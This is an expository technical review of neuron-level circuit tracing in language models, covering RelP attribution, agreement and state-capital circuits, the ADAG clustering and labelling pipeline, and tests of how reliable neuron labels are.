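Each task has 300 such pairs for finding a circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it. The measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. The researchers averaged each unit's attribution score over the 300 pairs, kept the k units with the highest averages, and computed faithfulness and completeness for many values of k. A neuron is a separate node at each token position, so one that matters at both "secretaries" and "near" counts as two nodes.

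Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the projection back to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before that projection. With the same attribution method, their circuits were about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness and completeness. This would be expected if concepts line up with single coordinates mainly before the projection, and the attribution scores are consistent with that explanation. The scores vary much more before the projection and have more extreme values, so a search that takes the highest scores first needs fewer units. The scores before the projection are also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the high-scoring output coordinates are nearly all in the last two layers.

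The factor of about 100 appeared again in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. In Llama, however, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The remaining difference came from the attribution method.

### RelP in place of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients average the gradient while a unit moves from its value on the changed prompt x′ to its value on the original prompt x. For a unit v,

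IG(v) = Δv × (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken at v = v(x′) + (i/n)Δv for i = 1, …, n

Δv = v(x) − v(x′)

Each of the n steps requires its own backward pass through the model, and Arora and colleagues used ten. The result only approximates the true average, and other researchers have found it noisy in deep models.

The alternative is relevance patching, or RelP, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as a group led by Jafari. It takes a single gradient, but from a linearised version of the model:

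RelP(v) = Δv × ∂m_R/∂v

Here m_R is the measure as the linearised model computes it. If there is no changed prompt to compare with, zero takes the place of v(x′), and Δv is simply the unit's activation. The linearised model treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant:

| Operation | In the original model | Treated as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | the whole denominator |
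| SiLU, the nonlinear function in the MLP block | x · σ(x) | σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | Σ A_k v_k over earlier positions k | the attention pattern A |

The constants affect only the backward pass, so every activation and logit is the model's own and the graph needs no error terms. Anthropic's local replacement model also holds attention and normalisation fixed, but it needs error terms because a transcoder replaces the MLP blocks.

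One more rule, the half rule, is needed because Llama's MLP blocks are gated, so each neuron multiplies two numbers, g and u, that both depend on the input. The neuron's activation is h = g · σ(g) · u. If g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is about 0.88 and h is 5.28. With σ(g) held constant, the gradient with respect to g is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and multiplying by g gives g a score of 5.28. The same calculation gives u a score of 5.28, so the two scores sum to twice the activation. This factor doubles again at every further MLP block along a path, so a path through three blocks would be counted eight times. The half rule corrects this by dividing the gradient by two at each such multiplication, which gives g and u scores of 2.64 each.

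With this rule, the scores of the inputs to any step add up to the score of its output, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues call this property completeness, but "conservation" is a less confusing name because the property has nothing to do with ablating a circuit. Integrated gradients have the same property in theory, but only if the average is computed exactly.

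RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients, but the speedup can be less than tenfold. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring all neurons at one token position in Pythia-1B, a small research model, took about 40 seconds with RelP and about two minutes with integrated gradients.

RelP can miss redundant causes. In the OR gate y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), the ReLU is off when both units are 1. RelP treats the ReLU's gate as a constant, which is zero here, so it gives both units a score of zero, as the plain gradient does. Integrated gradients gives each unit 0.5. SiLU never switches off completely at a finite input, so in Llama the RelP scores would be small but not exactly zero. A circuit that omits such units should have poor completeness.

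The evidence that RelP is better also depends on the size of the units. Arora and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The score is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, against 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients. But an older method that uses the model's ordinary gradient also averaged 0.08. The linearisation therefore brought no visible gain over a plain gradient for large components, although it did for single neurons.

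### Agreement with 200 neurons

On the agreement tasks, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position (32 layers of 14,336). RelP made the neuron circuits about as small as those built from autoencoder features. It only slightly improved the circuits for autoencoder features trained on MLP outputs and did not improve those for features trained on the residual stream.

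Many of the neurons relate to grammar in an understandable way. Arora and colleagues inspected a circuit of 500 nodes for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, the circuit consists mostly of middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in the final layers and respond to the form of the verb. One of them, in layer 29, fires before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

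The result is strong evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but the agreement test doesn't require a full explanation of why the model wrote "have". Because m compares two forms of the same verb, it doesn't measure what makes a verb likely in the first place. A neuron that raises "have" and "has" equally adds nothing to m and does not belong in the circuit, even if the model would have written "parked" without it. The nodes are also all MLP neurons, so ablating the neurons outside the circuit leaves the attention heads running. The circuit therefore doesn't explain how attention carries the subject's number to the position of the verb.

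The choice of ablation is also unclear. Arora and colleagues define their circuits by mean ablation, but an appendix describes the agreement test as replacing activations with those from the changed prompt. Such replacement removes only what differs between "The parents" and "The parent", and OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers found that it made good scores much easier to get. In a variant of the test that computed attributions without changed prompts, Arora and colleagues reported results for mean ablation and zero ablation separately. Under both, neurons before the projection gave the smallest circuits and RelP beat integrated gradients. The ranking of methods therefore seems robust, but the figure of 200 neurons applies to one particular set-up.

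Templates also make the task easier. The subject is at the same position in every sentence of a task, so a node such as "this neuron at the second token" always has the same role, and its score can be averaged over the whole set. The held-out sentences have the same form as the training sentences. Arora and colleagues note that real text is not like this, so they also ran a variant without changed prompts. That variant used the same templates, so it shows that the method works without paired sentences but doesn't show whether it works on ordinary text.

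A graph also needs edges. The RelP weight of the edge from a source neuron s to a target neuron t is the activation of s times the linearised gradient of t with respect to s. To make edges comparable, the researchers convert this weight into a flow:

Flow(s→t) = [RelP(s→t) / v_t] × RelP(t)

The bracket is the share of t's activation that comes from s, and the second factor is t's contribution to the output. If s supplies a quarter of t's activation and t contributes 2 to the logit, the flow is 0.5. The method stops gradients that pass through other MLP blocks between s and t, to keep only direct effects.

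To test the edges, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the edges with the largest flows. Faithfulness passed 80% with about 100,000 edges, a better result than integrated gradients or RelP without the blocking achieved. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they also say there are at most 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%. The circuits that the paper's title calls small have few neurons but are still densely connected, with about 100 edges for each of the original 1,000 neurons. Even with that many edges, their faithfulness is lower than 200 neurons reach when all their connections are kept.

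### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's examples, this time on the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They asked the model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started its reply with "Answer:". They traced the sum of the five highest logits, rather than comparing two verbs, and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

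This left 257 neurons. A language model had described each one based on texts that activate it, and the researchers used these descriptions to pick out 23 neurons that seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: capital (six neurons), state (six), Dallas (two), Texas (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). Anthropic's graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same categories, even though it describes a different model and uses a different kind of unit.

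However, the researchers already knew which categories to look for, and some of the neurons fit them loosely. Of the two Dallas neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons is labeled "words ending in 'un'". These neurons are plausible parts of a path to "Austin", but a reader who did not know Anthropic's graph might have grouped them differently.

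Steering gives firmer evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a single factor between −4 and 4 and checked the most likely next token. Steering five of the six groups changed this token in ways that fit the groups' names. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the state group did not change the top prediction, although each of its neurons had passed the attribution threshold. This is another case where high attribution did not guarantee that a unit was needed.

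The researchers chose the factor separately for each group, and a factor of −4 reverses the sign of a neuron's activation and quadruples its size. As with the Texas features in Gemma-2-2b, the test therefore shows that the neurons can control the output, but not that the output depends on them. The researchers also did not ablate the other 234 neurons to see whether the 23 would still produce "Austin". The 23 neurons illustrate the circuit but have no faithfulness score of their own.

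Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079), which had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. Its description is the word "is" in text that refers to state capitals. They varied its strength from zero to twice the normal value on all 50 questions of this kind in their dataset and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Varying this neuron alone within that range could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

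This is better evidence than steering groups of neurons because the range is modest, it includes zero ablation, and the effect recurs across many questions. It also suggests that the model finds the state before the capital. If it went straight from Dallas to Austin, there would be no obvious reason for "Texas" to become the top output when a neuron for naming capitals changes. However, all 50 questions have the same form, so the neuron's role in other sentences about capitals is still unknown.

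### What selection leaves out

Choosing neurons by their descriptions works only if the descriptions reveal what the neurons do in the task, and for addition they mostly don't. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depends on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a random sum whose answer ends in a given digit than on a random sum whose answer doesn't. A value of 0.5 means no connection, and values near 1 or 0 mean a strong one.

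For each of the ten possible final digits of a sum, the researchers found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The clearest was L21/N10677, with an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1. It contributed 2.4% of the total logit on such sums and almost nothing on others. Its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. To check for chance findings, they also searched for neurons that track remainders with no role in decimal arithmetic, such as the remainder after division by 3, and found no strong ones.

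Neuron circuits can therefore contain the same kind of last-digit units that Anthropic found with learned features. But someone who used descriptions to pick out the meaningful neurons in the addition circuit would have discarded this last-digit neuron. The 234 neurons left out of the Texas diagram may also include meaningful ones. The researchers could find the arithmetic neurons because they knew what property to test for, but people studying an unfamiliar behaviour seldom know this.

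The researchers also removed 12 neurons from all these case studies by hand. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Since they are always active, the researchers judged that they carry no useful information about a particular task. Seven of the 12 nevertheless appear in the results of another case study, in which the model fills in a user's gender from a short remark about the user's habits. There they have average attributions between about 3% and 13.5% of the total, which makes several of them among the largest contributors listed. (The shares can't be added up, because one path may run through several of these neurons.)

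The attribution of the seven always-active neurons also differs between the cases. For answers of "non-binary" against the other two options, these neurons have AUROCs between 0.005 and 0.14, and values so close to 0 indicate a strong connection. The difference may have an uninteresting cause, such as the wording of the prompts, but it is hard to reconcile with the reason for leaving the neurons out. Removing neurons that are always active makes sense if the purpose is a readable diagram, but a list of what the output depended on should include them.

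Many neurons also have several meanings, so one description can be accurate for some texts and wrong for the prompt being explained. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count these meanings. Their system collects the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and a language model proposes everything the texts might have in common. The system splits these proposals into single conditions and groups the similar ones. It then rewrites each group's description several times, checking how well each version predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

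Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they examined. The averages for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B were between 2.2 and 2.5. These numbers are rough because they depend on how finely the system splits and groups the conditions. The descriptions are also imperfect, and for Llama the correlation between predicted and actual activations was between 0.39 and 0.52 even after the rewriting.

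None of this affects faithfulness or completeness, which depend on what happens when a neuron changes, not on how it is labelled. If 200 neurons reproduce the agreement behaviour, they do so whatever else they respond to. But it does make the graph harder to interpret. A node labelled "L17/N4140 was active" records a fact about the model, while the label "plural noun detected" is an interpretation that may fit only one of the neuron's meanings. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and learned features by the size of the circuits they give, but not by how easy they are to understand.

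### An agreement circuit of 18 neurons

Yao and colleagues also studied agreement but tried to describe a whole path from the subject to the verb, including the attention step. They worked on Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with 8,192 neurons and 8 attention heads. Its developers published copies of the model saved throughout training. The prompts have the form "The guard near the doctors", and the model has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are".

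Their measure is the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by that of the other form. From this they compute two scores:

Necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

Sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_ablated is the gap after mean ablation of the circuit. G_swapped is the gap when the circuit is given the activations it would have if the subject had the other number, while the rest of the model still processes the original sentence. G_other is the gap when the whole model is run on the other sentence. Necessity is roughly the inverse of completeness. Sufficiency here measures whether the circuit can reverse the choice of verb despite any information about the original subject that remains in the rest of the model. It differs from both faithfulness and precision because nothing outside the circuit is ablated.

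The circuit consists of one attention head and 18 neurons. To find it, Yao and colleagues started with 21 candidate neurons, most from a RelP ranking and a few picked by hand with the help of another method. They removed the three whose absence mattered least. Ten of the remaining neurons are at the subject. They are active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns. The head, the last of the eight in layer 13, carries the subject's number to the last position before the verb. At that position, three neurons promote the correct verb form and five work against it. Yao and colleagues kept the five opposing neurons because they wanted to describe the mechanism, not maximise a score. Ablating all five increases the gap by 24.7%.

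On 192 test pairs, the gap was 3.48 in the normal model and 0.76 when the researchers ablated the circuit, a necessity of 78%. With swapped activations it was −2.29. Since the other sentence gives −3.48, the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83%. The researchers ran the same tests on the head together with all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, and got a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%. In another test, they gave all of those neurons except the circuit's 18 their values from sentences whose subject had the opposite number, and the gap rose only slightly, to 3.54.

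The head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, and adding the 18 neurons raises these scores by 11 and 15 percentage points. The ten neurons at the subject feed the head, so its scores already include part of their influence. Even so, much of the circuit's effect passes through the head, which a graph of MLP neurons doesn't contain. A single direction out of the head's 256 has about the same effect as the whole head.

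The circuit also worked on sentences not used to find it. With relative clauses in place of the prepositional phrase, necessity was between 76% and 86% and sufficiency between 80% and 89%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, each paired with a hand-made version in the other grammatical number, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%. New subjects, new verbs and extra adjectives changed the results little. The Wikipedia sentences tested the circuit on ordinary text, a check the Llama circuits lack, but they still had to fit a pattern in which one subject determines one verb.

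The circuit's sufficiency fell to 42% when the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The swapped activations reduced the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still preferred the original verb. The model handled these sentences as well as before, so it must have used other components. The researchers suspect that the neurons at the last position only work directly after a noun. A circuit that scores well on a family of prompts may therefore fail on a prompt that differs by one word.

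Yao and colleagues call their procedure a series of judgement calls and don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or the best. They checked how much the RelP ranking depends on its settings. When they let gradients pass through later MLP blocks instead of blocking them, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. Integrated gradients agreed with RelP on 44 of the top 50. All 18 neurons of the circuit were in the top 35 each time. The selection of the strongest neurons is therefore fairly reliable, but which neurons end up in a circuit of hundreds depends heavily on the settings.

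Because neurons need no separately trained dictionary, the researchers could apply the method to copies of the model from different stages of training. They counted how many subject neurons were needed to reach 50% on both scores. After 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verbs in 99% of the test pairs, but reaching 50% on both scores took about 555 neurons. By step 18,000 the number had fallen to 21, and at the end of training it was 31. The main attention head also changed, from one in layer 15 to the one in layer 13.

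Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, which differed only in their random seed, mostly followed the same course but ended with circuits of different sizes. In the eight runs without training problems, the final circuit had between 6 and 58 neurons. Late in training, one of the other two runs lost much of its ability to choose the right verb and then relearned it, and its final circuit had 255 neurons. The number of neurons an explanation needs therefore depends partly on chance in training, and finding a circuit of 18 neurons in one model doesn't mean that another model will have a similarly small one.

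## ADAG: shortening a graph by grouping and naming its neurons

A circuit of 18 neurons is short enough to list, but many graphs have hundreds of nodes. After tracing such graphs in Llama, Arora and colleagues concluded that readers needed a principled way to group neurons and better descriptions of the groups. The same team then built a pipeline to do both, described in *ADAG* ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs"; Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The pipeline traces a graph with RelP for every prompt in a dataset and computes a profile for each neuron. It then clusters neurons with similar profiles and has language models describe each cluster.

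### What drives a neuron and what it drives

To label a neuron, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens its output directly promotes. Both kinds of evidence concern the position at which the neuron fires. Arora and colleagues suspected this evidence was too narrow, so they traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction.

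An attribution profile therefore covers the whole prompt and the final output. For a neuron f on a prompt x, it consists of two vectors:

Input(f, x) = (x_i · ∂f/∂x_i) for every token i of the prompt

Output(f, x) = (f · ∂y_j/∂f) for every candidate next token j

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, and y_j is the logit of candidate j. The gradients are those of the linearised model. Arora and colleagues leave out the start-of-text marker, which receives most of the input attribution in later layers.

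Take three invented neurons on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Neuron | Input: "state" | Input: "Dallas" | Output: "Austin" | Output: "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

All three respond mainly to "Dallas", so labels based on what activates them would be much the same. The output vectors show that C works against the answer that A and B promote.

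### The clustering objective

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input vectors, a, and of their output vectors, b. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2ab / (a + b)

For A and B, a is 0.95 and b is 0.89, so s is 0.92. For A and C, a is also 0.95 but b is −0.57, so s is 0, whereas a plain average would be 0.19. The difference matters for steering because a cluster whose members push in opposite directions may have little effect as a whole.

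The final similarity S of two neurons is the average of s over the prompts whose graphs contain both, or zero if there are no such prompts. Two neurons that have the same function, one for Texas and one for California, may therefore have zero similarity. This helps explain why many clusters concern a single state.

The pipeline then applies spectral clustering to the matrix of similarities. If D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S, the method computes

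L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and uses the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons. An ordinary algorithm, k-means, groups neurons that are close together in these coordinates. This is a standard approximation to minimising

Σ (similarity between cluster P and all other neurons) / (total similarity of P's members to all neurons)

where the sum runs over the k clusters. The denominator discourages very small clusters. The researchers choose k by hand.

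Since earlier groupings were manual, there was no accepted score for a good cluster. Arora and colleagues chose three measures and compared variants of the method on their 50 questions about state capitals. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other one. The results for 64 clusters include:

| Method | Variation in cluster size (lower is better) | Silhouette (higher is better) | Pairs with fully opposed outputs |
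|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean, negatives set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| The same, without normalisation by D | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward's hierarchical clustering on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

ADAG gives balanced clusters and keeps opposing neurons apart, though it doesn't have the best silhouette score. Even the highest score, 0.27, is low, so the boundaries between clusters are blurred with every method. All three measures are based on cluster sizes and the profiles, so they don't show whether intervening on the neurons in a cluster has similar effects.

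### From neurons to the label "Dallas Texas"

C44, one of the 64 clusters, illustrates the remaining steps. Arora and colleagues average the profiles of its neurons to get one input vector and one output vector per prompt. For the input vector, a version of Llama 8B trained to describe neurons receives the prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted and proposes descriptions of what drives the cluster. A second model, the simulator, receives only a proposed description and the plain prompts, and predicts the score of every token. Arora and colleagues keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the true scores. For the output vector, Claude Haiku 4.5 both proposes the descriptions and predicts the scores, which range from −10 to 10 for each candidate next token.

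The winning input description for C44 is "mentions of specific locations including cities", with examples including "Dallas" but also "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach". The output description is about state capitals and cities in general. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 uses the descriptions of all the clusters to give each cluster a label of one to three words. The label for C44 is "Dallas Texas".

The label is more specific than either description, at least in the shortened form printed in the appendix. This may be because the summarising model usually also receives example prompts and is instructed to make labels distinctive and as specific as possible. A cluster's label can therefore depend on which other clusters it must be distinguished from.

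A human expert described eight neuron groups from the manually annotated Texas circuit, using the same information that the models received, and the simulators scored both the human and the automatic descriptions. For inputs, the mean correlation was 0.779 for the human descriptions and 0.774 for the automatic ones. For outputs, it was 0.648 and 0.812. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because each was the best of 20 candidates according to the same simulator. For inputs, the human descriptions still scored higher on four of the eight groups, including "say Austin" (0.665 against 0.437).

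Readable groups may not require attribution profiles. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the descriptions of the transcoder features in a graph from Gemma-2-2B and asked it to group them. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with some 585 features. Annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

ADAG compares human and automatic groups on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 80.8% for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the automatic method, which forms groups from descriptions of the same kind. In another test, which used texts that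 activate the features, the scores for human and automatic groups were nearly the same, at 81.8% and 81.7%, compared with 54.7% for random groups.

The simple method also found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. But the simple method ignores a feature's position and connections, and for arithmetic Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture the known structure. ADAG can separate neurons that grouping by description would combine, as with A and C in the invented example. It is unclear whether ADAG's clusters are better in practice, because the two methods were tested with different scores.

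### Steering the clusters

On the Dallas question, Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues set each cluster in the graph to zero in turn. Without C44, "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. This fits C44's label well, since the model still tends to name a capital but gives more probability to those of other states. Without C2, "capital city first token", the answer became "Texas" at 93.4%. Of the other 23 clusters listed, 22 left "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4%.

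The results for other questions are less clear. For a question whose answer is Sacramento, removing the cluster labelled "Los Angeles California" still left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. For a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model seems to give "Georgia" a higher probability than "Atlanta" even before any cluster is removed. "Atlanta" starts at about 34%, judging by the clusters whose removal barely changes the output. Removing the cluster labelled "not[southern capitals]" lowered "Atlanta" to 26.6% and raised "Georgia" to 72.3%, although "not" marks a cluster that suppresses something, so the label implies that "Atlanta" should rise. According to its longer description, the cluster suppresses the names of states as well as capitals. The result makes sense if the cluster suppresses "Georgia" more strongly than "Atlanta", but the short label omits the states, which one needs to know about to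 predict this.

Arora and colleagues also ran the pipeline on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, where two clusters were decisive for the Dallas question. Removing the cluster labeled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%, and removing "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%. The researchers describe the second as a broad cluster for capitals, so its label is far too narrow.

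The pipeline produced 256 clusters from 10,000 sums, and the researchers tested those that appear in the graph for 18 + 24. Removing or doubling any one of them did not change the top answer, 42. The cluster "sums near 42" is active mostly for sums near 40 or 140, as its label suggests, but the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8% without it. Removing "correct even operand sums" had a small effect consistent with its label, raising the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%. Several clusters may support the same answer, as in an OR gate, but testing this would require removing them together.

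The most practical test concerns a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In it, a user in a hurry has five pills left and has forgotten which one to take next. Arora and colleagues traced over 150 variants of this prompt, grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, and sampled 50 replies to the original prompt for each intervention. A language model judged the replies, classifying 28% of those generated without steering as harmful.

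| Cluster | Neurons | Harmful replies when set to zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 22 | 28% | 66% |
| Advice safety refusal | 17 | 46% | 42% |

The first two clusters have large effects in opposite directions. The first behaves as its label implies, and the second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint. Both clusters' attributions also track the rate of harmful replies across the variants. These findings are useful because nobody had to guess beforehand which words mattered.

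The labels are misleading in the other three rows. Removing "medication safety deflection" ended the harmful replies, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" made them more common. For 10 of the 20 clusters, both interventions gave a rate above 28%. Some of these differences are within the reported error of about six percentage points, but the pattern suggests that disturbing the model can itself make harmful replies more common. Steering random groups of neurons of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to a cluster, but Arora and colleagues report no such control.

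### Fewer groups, the same number of neurons

ADAG makes a graph shorter. In the pills experiment, it represents 417 neurons with 20 labels. The earlier manual diagram for the Dallas question had only six groups but left out most of the neurons. ADAG assigns every neuron to a cluster, so its list is longer, with 25 clusters in the steering table for this question. Many of these clusters are weak and have labels about other states. The published diagram shows only the 50 strongest edges between clusters.

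Clustering doesn't reduce the number of neurons needed to reproduce the output. Keeping a cluster while ablating the rest still means keeping each of its neurons, and clamping the cluster requires a value for each. A cluster of 13 neurons corresponds to 13 predicates, and the label "pills safety redirect" doesn't specify the neurons' values. Clustering also doesn't change the full graph's faithfulness or completeness. A diagram of a few selected clusters would need its own scores, which Arora and colleagues don't give.

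Besides making a graph easier to read, clusters can help test neurons that are backups for each other. If two such neurons have similar profiles, they may end up in the same cluster, and removing that cluster tests them together. This works only if the tracing step finds both neurons, and RelP can miss redundant causes.

### Tests of GPT-4's neuron labels

Using one model to describe neurons and another to score the descriptions goes back to a 2023 OpenAI project, in which GPT-4 labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. Only 0.6% of the neurons had labels that scored this high.

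In their first, observational test, they generated words and phrases that fit each label and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two shares, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels were therefore informative, but wrong too often to rely on.

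Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could get high scores. OpenAI's score used ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts reveals the mistake is about 0.5%. ADAG's simulators score a description on all the prompts in the dataset, which is more thorough. But the capitals prompts all have the same form, so a high score for "Dallas Texas" doesn't measure how the neurons behave in a news report from Dallas.

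In the second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For a concept such as numbers or locations, they chose tasks that depend on it, like converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, then replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with their values from another prompt. If these neurons carried the concept, the answer should change to fit the other prompt. On most tasks, they did about as well as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept did much better.

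This result counts against using labels to find the neurons behind a behaviour. ADAG instead selects neurons by their attribution on the task and labels them afterwards, so a poor label can't remove a neuron from the graph. A poor label can still make a reader expect the wrong effect, as the clusters with "safety" in their labels show.

Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for instance, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

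### Would the same neuron get the same label again?

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) study how far one can trust a neuron's label when it is chosen from a limited set of examples. The methods they consider pick the concept, from a fixed list of C, that best matches the neuron's activity on n examples. They call a good match "faithfulness", but "fit" is clearer here because the test involves no ablation.

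If fit is the share of examples on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

fit of the chosen concept ≥ fit of the best concept − 2r

r = √[ ln(2C/δ) / 2n ]

Both fits are the values one would measure on unlimited data. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so the chosen concept's fit is within 0.046 of the best concept's fit.

A label can be close to the best available one and still be poor. If a neuron is active on 5% of examples, a concept that never occurs agrees with it on the other 95%. A stricter measure divides the number of examples where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds. Only examples where at least one holds then count towards n. If there are 500 of them, the margin grows from 0.046 to about 0.21.

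To assess stability, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap: they draw 100 new datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and run the labelling method on each. They then count how often the method chooses each label and collect the most frequent labels into a set that covers most of the runs. They tested two labelling methods, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect, on three vision models but no language models. NetDissect compares a neuron's activity with annotated image regions, while CLIP-Dissect uses a model that links images and text.

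| Vision model | CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels covering 90% of runs | NetDissect: runs won by the top label | NetDissect: labels covering 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

A single label can thus be much less certain than it looks, and a method that is stable on one model may be unstable on another. The check also takes little extra computing time. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added only about 30%, because the network has to process the images only once.

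Yan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound assumes that the right concept is on the list and fits better than every other concept by a known margin. This assumption is doubtful for a neuron with several meanings. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they reuse the same examples. If the original images are unrepresentative, all the runs can produce the same wrong label.

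Applying the guarantee to ADAG would take further work. Its language models write descriptions freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, and do so after receiving the prompts used for scoring. One could fix the 20 candidates first and score them on new prompts, but ADAG's score is a correlation, for which Yan and colleagues give measurements but no formula. The bootstrap would be easy to apply by resampling the 50 questions and repeating the clustering and labelling. Arora and colleagues don't report such a test, but their appendix prints two sets of short labels for the same capitals clusters. Most pairs are close, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas", but the cluster labelled "Los Angeles California" in one table is labelled "state tokens" in the other.

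## WASD: searching for a sufficient set of activation conditions

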